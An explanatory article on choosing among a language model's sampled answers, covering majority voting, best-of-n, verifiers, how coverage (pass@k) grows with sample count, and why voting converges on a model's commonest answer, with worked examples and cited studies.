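# The limits of majority voting, best-of-n and other ways of choosing among a language model's answers

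## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and in ordinary use it chooses each token partly by chance. Someone who asks a model the same question ten times will usually get several different answers, some right and some wrong. Developers make use of this by having the model answer many times and keeping one answer. The model itself does not change, so any gain in accuracy comes from the extra computation it does when answering, which researchers call inference compute or test-time compute.

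A candidate is one complete answer the model produces for a question. The sample budget, N, is the number of candidates per question, and the selection rule is the procedure that turns those candidates into one returned answer. Some rules need only the candidates, while others also need a judge, which is anything that assesses candidates. A judge may be a verifier, which accepts or rejects each candidate (a unit test for a program, a proof checker for a proof). It may also be a reward model, which is trained to give each candidate a numerical score, or a language model instructed to grade.

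How much selection can improve a model's answers depends heavily on the task, because some tasks come with a reliable check and most do not. What limits the improvement, and whether better selection rules or better judges can move those limits, also depend heavily on the task. So does whether the gain happens once or keeps adding to performance from year to year. A forecaster of AI capability can extrapolate the gain only if it keeps adding.

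### Why the same question gets different answers

At each step the model assigns a number, the logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The temperature, T, is the setting that controls how much chance enters when the system turns logits into a choice. A token i with logit ℓᵢ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

If two tokens' logits differ by 1, the token with the higher logit is 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at 2. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A different token early in a derivation can change everything after it, so small random choices can lead to different final answers.

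As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token. This is greedy decoding, and if nothing else in the system adds randomness, it produces the same text every time, so a second sample adds nothing. At very high temperatures the text becomes nonsense. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied the temperatures in between for four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. On some, the model is right at temperature zero and gets steadily worse as the temperature rises. On the others, it is wrong at zero, and its chance of success rises to a single peak and then falls. Sampling can produce correct answers to this second group of questions, which greedy decoding always gets wrong.

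No fixed temperature was best at every sample budget. The ideal mixture of temperatures beat each fixed one by about 10% for at least some budgets, but a single temperature chosen to suit the budget recovered much of that advantage. All four models were small (the largest has about 20 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not apply to frontier systems. The results still suggest that using one temperature for all samples, the usual practice, sacrifices little performance if that temperature has been tuned.

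A model can reach the same final answer through many different chains of reasoning. For a given question, model and temperature, the probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. Selecting among the sampled answers does not change these probabilities.

### The basic procedures

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school word problems. Best-of-n is older. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries, and *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 long answers to open-ended questions.

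Majority voting, or self-consistency, needs no judge. The model reasons through the question N times, and a short program extracts only the final answer from each candidate and returns the most frequent one. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, prefer the name plurality voting, since the winner may hold less than half the votes. The rule needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays almost never agree word for word, so voting on essays would require a measure of whether two texts agree, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

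In best-of-n, a judge scores each of the n candidates and the system returns the one with the highest score. The judge is usually a reward model, often one trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. Best-of-n doesn't need to check whether candidates give the same answer, so it works for essays and summaries as well as for arithmetic.

Score-weighted voting combines majority voting and best-of-n. It groups candidates by final answer, as majority voting does, then adds up the judge's scores within each group and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose that, of six candidates, three end in 12 with scores of 0.2 each, two end in 15 with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and one ends in 18 with a score of 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, which has three votes. Best-of-n returns 18, which has the highest single score. Score-weighted voting returns 15, whose total is 1.1, compared with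 0.9 for 18 and 0.6 for 12. We can't tell from the rules alone which answer is correct.

In resampling with a verifier, the model writes one candidate at a time, and the system returns the first that the verifier accepts. The number of samples varies, though the system may cap it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this from ranking, because a verifier checks each candidate against a standard of correctness, while a ranker only picks the best one available. If every candidate is wrong, a ranker still returns one, but a sound verifier rejects them all. A common variant draws a fixed number of candidates, discards those that fail the check and ranks the rest by a score.

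All of these rules also need a way to handle ties and cases where the model returns no usable answer. How they handle these cases can determine whether selection appears to help.

### Other ways to spend computation on an answer

Choosing among finished answers is one of several ways to use inference compute, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes sampling in parallel as the most common. Longer reasoning instead puts the extra computation into a single answer, with the model writing more steps before answering, so there are no alternatives to choose from. As Hariri and colleagues point out, if the model misreads the question at the start, it has to correct the mistake within the same chain of reasoning.

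Revision asks the model to criticise a finished draft and rewrite it. This can repair a wrong answer and can also spoil a right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write down the balance. If first drafts are right with frequency p, and revision repairs a fraction r of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction d of the right ones, accuracy changes by

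$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

If revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, a model that is already right 80% of the time gains no accuracy from revising, and a more accurate model gets worse. Choosing among separate answers leaves each one unchanged, so a correct early attempt remains available, though the selection rule may not select it.

Tree search scores partial solutions, extends the promising ones and abandons the rest. This saves a lot of computation when the scores are accurate. However, the search may abandon every partial solution that leads to the correct answer, and further computation cannot then recover it. Choosing only among finished answers avoids this particular error.

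Further training differs from all of these methods because it changes the model, and therefore the probabilities of its answers. Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These models improve partly because of the training and partly because their answers are longer. Stroebl and colleagues therefore leave such training out of their account of inference scaling. In practice, people combine the methods. A developer can sample a reasoning model 100 times and take a vote, a tree search can end with a vote, and some training runs use candidates that a verifier has accepted.

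Selection also relies on discarded attempts having no lasting effects. This is true for a mathematics problem, but not for an agent that sends messages or changes files, because its first attempt changes the conditions for its second. Yang and colleagues therefore had their agents draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that one.

### Two conditions for success

Selection returns a correct answer only if at least one candidate is correct and the selection rule picks a correct one. Yang and colleagues express final accuracy as the chance that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the chance that the rule picks a correct one when it does.

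Researchers use a few standard measures to track the two conditions. Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, either for a single question or averaged over a test. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k candidates is correct; the name comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). No selection rule can score higher than the coverage of the candidates it chooses from, and an oracle, a judge that never errs, would score exactly that. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation–verification gap as coverage minus the accuracy reached after selection, so a large gap means that selection often misses correct answers among the candidates. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the term differently,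 and there a positive gap is desirable because it means that selection beats a single sample.

Four invented questions illustrate the measures. On question A, the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On B, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. On C, it gives the correct answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. On D, it never gives the correct answer. The samples are independent, so if each is correct with probability p, at least one of k samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

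| Question | Correct answer, one sample | Commonest wrong answer | Coverage, 100 samples | Majority voting as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | at most 40% | about 100% | correct |
| B | 30% | 45% | about 100% | wrong |
| C | 1% | 40% | 63% | wrong |
| D | 0% | any | 0% | wrong |
| Average | about 23% | | about 66% | 25% |

Coverage is nearly three times the single-sample figure, because 100 attempts are almost certain to include a correct answer to B and more likely than not to include one to C. With unlimited attempts, coverage would approach 75%, since more sampling doesn't help with D.

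Majority voting gets almost none of this. It raises accuracy on A from 60% to nearly 100%, which adds 10 points to the average. On B and C the most common answer is wrong, so accuracy falls from 30% and 1% to almost zero, which subtracts nearly 8 points. The net gain is about 2 points. At 100 samples, the generation–verification gap is roughly 40 points.

A verifier that never erred would close the gap. Resampling until it accepted an answer would take an average of 1.7 attempts on A, 3.3 on B and 100 on C, and would never finish on D. The table gives no figure for best-of-n because the result depends on the judge. With 100 candidates per question, a perfect judge would reach 66%, and a judge that scored at random would get 23%, the same as a single sample. A judge that reliably scored wrong answers higher would get close to zero, even on A.

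Yang and colleagues drew three candidates per task from each of five lower-priced reasoning models and had the same model choose among them. On 60 mathematics problems, Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 31 with a single attempt. With three candidates, it produced at least one correct answer for 38 problems but submitted a correct answer for only 30, so its selection errors erased the gain from the extra samples.

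On programming tasks, the gap between how often a correct program was available and how often one was submitted depended almost entirely on the selection rule. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of the 500 combinations of task and model, across five models. With a model acting as judge, 376 submissions were correct, a gap of about 16 percentage points. In many of the losses, the judge returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437 and cut the gap to 4 points. Choosing the program that passed the most of the examples printed with the task gave 453 correct submissions, a gap of less than 1 point. All three rules chose from the same programs. Programming is a favourable case because programs can be tested on the printed examples, whereas no such check was available for the mathematics problems.

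## How often a correct answer is among the candidates

Coverage is how often a correct answer is among the candidates, and no selection method can score higher than that. As the number of samples grows, coverage rises quickly for a single question but slowly for a whole test.

### A single question

If each of k samples is independently correct with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, coverage is 10% with ten samples, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. With 1,000 samples, the chance that none is correct is about 1 in 23,000. For any small p, coverage reaches 63% with roughly 1/p samples and 95% with roughly 3/p.

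p can easily be small when a problem takes many steps. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the example of a ten-step problem on which a model gets each step right half the time. About one attempt in a thousand then succeeds, and the model needs 709 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one correct answer.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one sample to the next. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) checked this on 500 mathematics questions that a small model from Meta's open-weight Llama family had answered 256 times in each of five sessions. A question's success rate barely differed between sessions. The formula does not apply when later attempts build on earlier ones, for example when a model repairs a program after reading its error messages.

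Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the number of correct ones, c, and estimate coverage at k as

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples, out of the n, that contain no correct answer. If one of ten samples is correct, half of all sets of five contain it, so the estimate for k = 5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula would give 41%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, whereas the estimator above is unbiased. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the unbiased estimator works only for k up to n. Any figure for a larger k is an extrapolation.

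### Ten thousand attempts per question

Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five tasks in 2024. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems and MATH contains harder ones, all with known final answers. In MiniF2F-MATH, the model writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems with hidden tests. In SWE-bench Lite, the model resolves real issues from software projects by editing the code so that the project's tests pass. The team drew 10,000 samples per question on subsets of 128 to 140 questions from each of the first four tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a session of navigating and editing files, it drew 250 per issue.

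Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. GPT-4o beat the Llama and DeepSeek models on every task when each model had one attempt, but with enough samples those models overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt results.

| Task | Model | Samples | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | about 27% | 98.44% |
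| MATH | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| CodeContests | all eight Pythia models | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The 56% result on SWE-bench attracted attention because the best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43% of the issues. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model resolved more issues than single attempts with GPT-4o (29.6% compared with 24%) and cost less (about $11 in total compared with $39). However, the 56% counts an issue as resolved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's grading tests, and a developer with a new bug often won't have such tests yet.

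Repeated sampling can fail completely. None of the eight models in Pythia, a family of small open models, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to a shortage of code in the models' training data. On MATH, however, even the Pythia model with 160 million parameters reached 57% coverage. It seems unlikely that such a small model can really solve more than half of these problems, so some of that coverage is probably luck.

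For most tasks and models, a simple formula describes coverage c after k samples:

$$c \approx \exp(a\,k^{b})$$

Both a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH they are −1.33 and −0.43, which gives coverage of 26% at one sample, 83% at 100 and 97.5% at 10,000. The measured figures for the last two were 82.9% and 98.44%. The fit was worse on MiniF2F-MATH, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for the same model. The curve looks nearly straight over much of its range when plotted against the logarithm of k, so people often describe coverage as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in samples adds about the same number of percentage points.

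For the two tasks without an automatic verifier, the team also tested how well majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and score-weighted voting could pick correct answers from the same samples. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples. The accuracy of the selection method that gained most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. A hundred times as many samples therefore added 15.5 points to coverage but less than one point to the accuracy of the returned answers, and the generation–verification gap grew from 42 to 57 points.

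### Why the average grows slowly

Each question with a nonzero p converges fast, yet average coverage keeps climbing over four orders of magnitude. The reason is that questions differ enormously in difficulty. Take an invented test with equal numbers of questions at four values of p:

| p | 1 sample | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
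| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Between 10 and 1,000 samples, each tenfold increase adds 23 to 25 points to the average, so the curve is log-linear. Each increase solves harder questions than the last. Going from 10 samples to 100 mostly solves questions that a single sample has a 1% chance of getting right, and going from 100 to 1,000 mostly solves those with a 0.1% chance. The next tenfold increase could add only 9 points, because this test has no harder questions left.

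Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this pattern in the Pythia samples on MATH. On each problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. They also worked out the exact condition. Suppose that, for values of p close to zero, the density of questions at p is C·p^(b−1), with b now positive. Then for large k

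$$-\log(\text{coverage}) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, here just a constant. A rough argument shows where the power law comes from. After k samples, the model has solved most questions with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore about the share of questions with p under 1/k, and adding up the density from zero to 1/k gives a number proportional to k^(−b). The team proved the converse as well, under mild conditions: if coverage follows a power law, the questions must have this distribution near zero.

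The exponent b depends on the test as well as on the model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 0.43 on MATH and 0.11 on CodeContests. Halving the shortfall, measured as −log(coverage), takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is about five times as many on MATH and more than 500 times on CodeContests. A forecaster therefore can't use one test's exponent for another.

Using a test's average accuracy in the single-question formula is also a mistake. The four invented questions A to D of the previous section have an average single-sample accuracy of about 23%. From that average, the formula gives a coverage of almost 100% after 100 samples, but the true coverage is 66%. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average always overestimates coverage when questions differ in difficulty.

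Extrapolating from a small number of samples is risky too. Kazdan and colleagues describe a case where the share of unsolved questions is the sum of two terms, one large and shrinking quickly, the other small and shrinking slowly. The first samples reveal only the first term, so a line fitted to them predicts far too much progress. They instead estimate the distribution of p across questions, using a beta distribution, spend more of the samples on the hardest questions, and compute coverage from the result. When they checked predictions against 10,000 real samples per problem, this method matched or beat the older ones in every comparison.

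Their predicted curve always approaches 100% eventually, because a beta distribution contains no group of questions with p exactly zero. But if the model has no chance at all on some share of the questions, coverage stops at 100% minus that share. In the example with questions A to D, it stopped at 75%. Data cannot show which case applies, because a question with p = 0 and one with a p of one in a million look the same after 10,000 failures.

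### Lucky guesses, faulty reasoning and faulty tests

Coverage gives full credit for a question if any attempt succeeds, no matter how. The clearest problem is that a model can score well by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing and guesses at random ten times will include the right answer 94% of the time. For this reason, *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed all multiple-choice questions from a visual mathematics test before computing coverage, and *INFUSER* (2026) left out tests that consist only of such questions.

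Short numerical answers have a milder version of the problem. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Sixty-four random guesses would include the correct answer 6% of the time, and 10,000 would almost always include it. Models probably guess better than chance, because they favour plausible numbers. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 so that repeated guessing doesn't inflate coverage. This limit works reasonably well for open answers but doesn't help with multiple choice, where even 10 guesses are too many.

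Another remedy is to count only the questions that the model answers correctly often enough. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions on which a single sample is correct with probability at least τ. Of questions A to D, with success rates of 60%, 30%, 1% and 0%, one meets a threshold of 50%, two meet 20% and three meet 0.5%. On four-option questions, any threshold well above 25% excludes pure guessing. But a high threshold also excludes rare but genuine solutions, which are valuable wherever a reliable verifier can find them.

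Correct final answers can also come from wrong reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and judged more than 90% of them sound. Large sample budgets add rare correct answers on harder problems, and the reasoning behind these appears to be sound less often. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) examined 270 correct answers that had each appeared only once among a question's samples and had lost the vote. The method was wrong in 16% of them, and another 16% contained a minor mistake; 44% were fully correct, and most of the rest skipped steps.

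Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions by Llama and Qwen models on three tests of increasing difficulty. Flawed solutions with correct answers were more common on the harder tests. They inflated coverage more than best-of-n accuracy, so the gap between the two narrows when only sound solutions count. The standard was strict, since a solution that left out essential steps counted as flawed. The team did not test models that write very long chains of reasoning.

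Automating this check is difficult. A metric called CoT-Pass@k counts a candidate only if its answer is correct and a language model approves its reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 solutions with correct answers and changed one number in the middle of each. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. The metric was 19.7 points below ordinary coverage for an earlier generation of models and 4.1 points below it for current small ones. This smaller gap can't establish that newer models reason more soundly, because the judges miss planted errors.

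Bad reasoning behind a correct answer doesn't matter to someone who only needs the number. But if coverage is meant to show that a model can solve a type of problem, answers that are correct by luck make the model look more capable than it is. They also help little with selection, because a judge that read the reasoning carefully would reject them.

The tests used to grade answers are sometimes unreliable. In SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found 34 issues, 11.3% of the total, whose test results varied between runs on the same code. Over many attempts, a wrong solution becomes more likely to pass by chance, so they ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result. Excluding the 34 issues lowered coverage only from 56% to 54%, so flaky tests explain little of the gain. Tests can also consistently accept wrong programs, which limits resampling in a different way.

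CodeContests has the opposite fault, because its tests can reject correct programs. For 35 of the 122 problems with reference solutions in Python, some supposedly correct solutions fail the tests, often because the tests accept only one output where the problem allows several. Measured coverage is then too low, or depends on whether the model happens to produce the expected output.

The answer to one GSM8K question, about bets on horse races, is listed as $3 in the answer key but should be $3.50. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only question it was marked as failing. The weaker 8B model sometimes answered $3 and was marked as having solved it.

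### Coverage of more recent models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published coverage curves for newer models in October 2025. It used FrontierMath, its own set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which have large integers or complicated expressions as answers that nobody could guess. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, made 32 attempts at each of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the less difficult part of the set. Epoch also used 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

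| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

GPT-5 gained 5.4 points from the first doubling and 1.5 from the fifth, and ChatGPT Agent's gains fell from 6.9 points to 4.0, whereas a log-linear curve would gain the same number of points with every doubling. The formula that fitted the 2024 data doesn't fit these results either. It implies that −log(coverage) shrinks by the same proportion with each doubling, but for GPT-5 it shrank by 14%, 11%, 8%, 6% and then 4%. Most problems in the set were apparently ones that GPT-5 either could solve within a few attempts or almost never solved.

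From this trend, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%, though it might keep growing very slowly. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. After 132 failures on a problem, a p of up to about 2% is still plausible. The test therefore rules out a large number of moderately hard problems among those still unsolved, but some very hard ones could still be solvable with enough attempts.

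On easier tests, the curves flatten because very few problems are left to solve. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) compared several versions of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. As the number of samples increased, all of them levelled off at about 93.3% on AIME 2024 (28 of 30 problems) and 99.2% on the hardest level of MATH. One version reached the AIME figure with 8 samples, and the others needed 16 to 32.

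The log-linear shape does not hold in these measurements of newer models. However, they cover far fewer samples than the 2024 experiments, and a curve for GPT-5 at 10,000 samples might look different. Still, there is no theoretical reason to expect a log-linear curve in general, because the shape depends on how many questions a test has at each level of difficulty. Extrapolating coverage therefore requires the curve for the particular model and test.

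Coverage depends on the token limit as well as the number of samples. A reasoning model that reaches the limit before stating an answer fails that attempt. Taşaltı and colleagues found that raising the limit changed coverage at 64 samples by more than 50 points, so two coverage figures are comparable only if their limits are similar. Training can also raise single-sample accuracy while lowering coverage at large k, as *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole coverage curve.

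A model's coverage limit is a poor guide to what its successors can solve. FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, had 48 problems at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in each of two runs and eight in total, which brought the number solved by any model in any run to nine. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, that number had risen to 13 before GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single run, including four that no model had solved before. Further runs with GPT-5.4 brought the total to 20, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. One of the new solutions seems to have relied on a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let the model skip much of the intended work. These counts are for the original problem set, which Epoch AI replaced with a revised version in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru.

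## Why majority voting converges on the model's commonest answer

As the number of votes grows, majority voting almost always returns the answer the model is most likely to give. Accuracy on a single question therefore approaches 100% if that answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. Accuracy on a whole test levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, which is usually well below coverage.

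### The proof and the rate

Suppose the most common answer to a question has probability p₁ and another answer has a smaller probability p₂. After N samples, the most common answer's lead is the number of times it has appeared minus the number of times the other answer has. On average, each sample adds p₁ − p₂ to the lead, which is positive. By the law of large numbers, the lead divided by N converges to p₁ − p₂ as N grows, so the probability that the lead is zero or negative approaches zero.

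The same is true of every other rival. If the number of possible answers is finite, the chance that any rival ties or wins is at most the sum of the chances for each rival, so it also approaches zero as the number of samples grows. The one exception is when two or more answers are exactly tied as the model's most probable, in which case the winner remains random among them however many samples are drawn.

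Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, work out how fast this happens. Call the lead after N samples L. For any positive number t, L ≤ 0 means that exp(−tL) is at least 1, and the chance of that is at most the average value of exp(−tL) (Markov's inequality). Since the samples are independent, this average is

$$\left(p_1e^{-t}+p_2e^{t}+1-p_1-p_2\right)^N$$

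The bracket is smallest when exp(t) = √(p₁/p₂), where it equals 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)². Because 1 − x is never more than exp(−x),

$$P(\text{rival ties or wins}) \le \exp\!\left(-N\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2\right)$$

If the most common answer appears 40% of the time and its rival 10%, about 46 samples bring this bound down to 1%. If the rival appears 35% of the time, it takes about 2,760 samples, and at 39% it takes about 73,000. The bound is somewhat cautious, and a normal approximation gives closer to 30 and 1,600 samples for the first two cases. But the bound correctly shows that when two answers have similar frequencies, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to separate them.

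When the most common answer is wrong, the same formula limits the chance that the correct answer ties or wins. On the invented question B, where the correct answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 45%, about 304 votes bring that chance below 1%. On question C, where the probabilities are 1% and 40%, 17 votes are enough. By the time the first correct answer to C appears, the wrong answer typically has about 40 votes. This helps explain the plateau that Brown and colleagues found on MATH.

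### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

The French mathematician Condorcet published a version of this result in 1785. In his jury theorem, each juror chooses between two verdicts and is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, a larger jury (of odd size) is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and the chance of a right verdict approaches 100% as the jury grows. With 101 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each juror is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and that chance approaches 0% as the jury grows.

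When there are more than two possible answers, majority voting over a model's answers requires less agreement than a jury does, because an answer can win with less than half the votes.

People are most likely to misunderstand the independence condition. Candidates are independent only given the question. They are separate draws from the same distribution of answers, so if the model tends to misread the question, that tendency affects every draw. A larger opinion poll measures a population's beliefs more accurately, but it doesn't make the population better informed. Similarly, more votes give a better estimate of the model's most common answer but don't correct the model's error on the question.

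Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 67.5%. For a randomly chosen question, a second answer is correct 75% of the time if the first was correct, but only 52% of the time if the first was wrong. If the votes were independent, each with a 67.5% chance of being correct, a majority vote among 101 answers would almost always be right, but it is actually right only about 58% of the time.

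### Accuracy over a whole test can rise and then fall

The same test shows that more votes can first help and then hurt:

| Votes | Questions at 90% | Questions at 45% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 40.7% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 39.2% | 69.4% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 36.7% | 68.3% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

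Accuracy peaks at five votes, 2.4 points above its single-vote level, and eventually falls to 17.5 points below that level. On the easier questions, accuracy soon reaches its maximum, while on the harder ones it keeps falling for hundreds of votes.

The reason is visible in the effect of adding two more votes to 2n + 1 existing ones. The outcome can change only if the existing majority rests on a single vote and both new votes go the other way. If each vote is correct with probability q, accuracy on the question changes by

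$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]^{n+1}\,(2q-1)$$

The last factor makes the change positive if q is above one half and negative if it is below. The factor q(1 − q) determines how quickly the changes shrink. At q = 90% it is 0.09, and each further pair of votes adds at most 36% of the previous pair's gain. At q = 45% it is 0.2475, and each further pair can cause up to 99% of the previous pair's loss. After many votes, nearly all the change therefore comes from questions where q is close to 50%.

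Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, appear to have been the first to observe this in language models. Earlier, *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, 2024) had reported that performance on a wide range of tests scales with the number of voters. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer four sets of multiple-choice questions and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On one of the sets, 500 claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. More votes made the model's most common verdict more likely to win. That verdict was correct on one claim, where the model gave it 67% of the time, but wrong on another, where the model gave it 56% of the time and the correct verdict 34% of the time.

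For two kinds of question and two possible answers, Chen and colleagues also derive the best number of votes. If a share α of the questions has accuracy p₁ above one half and the rest have accuracy p₂ below it, the peak is near

$$K^*=2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

For the test above this gives 4.1, which fits the peak at five votes and the near-tie at three. But the paper's theorem on when such a peak exists is unreliable. Its conditions contradict the paper's own formula for the effect of two more votes, and imply that accuracy on this test would rise forever. The formula implies that accuracy eventually falls if the chance that a single answer is correct is closer to 50% on the harder questions than on the easier ones, and eventually rises if it is further from 50%.

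### The full range of voting curves

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) extends this to any mixture of questions with two possible answers, and classifies every accuracy curve that voting can produce. Voting helps a question with q = 70% as much as it hurts one with q = 30%, so accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each stays at 50% for any number of votes. The curve depends only on the imbalance that remains at each distance from 50% after such pairs cancel, and this imbalance can be recovered from the whole curve. The mixture of questions can't always be recovered, because adding or removing cancelling pairs can leave the curve unchanged.

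Liu gives five mixtures that all have an accuracy of 75% with one vote:

| Share of questions, and chance of a correct vote on them | As votes increase | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% at 100%, 25% at 0% | constant | 75% |
| 67% at 100%, 33% at 25% | falls quickly | 66.7% |
| 70% at 90%, 30% at 40% | rises up to five votes, then falls | 70% |
| 58% at 100%, 21% at 60%, 21% at 20% | falls up to five votes, then rises | 79.2% |
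| 49% at 100%, 51% at 51% | rises very slowly | 100% |

We therefore can't predict whether voting will help from single-sample accuracy or from the first few points on the curve. In theory the curve can change direction infinitely often, although its rises and falls never total more than 50 percentage points.

If a researcher has J answers to each question, the data determine the accuracy of majority voting for any number of votes up to J, but generally not for more. Adding questions makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this limit. For example, suppose a model is right 51% of the time on every question in one test and 49% of the time on every question in another. With five votes, accuracy is about 52% on the first test and 48% on the second, a difference that a small experiment would easily miss. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the first test and 0%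 on the second.

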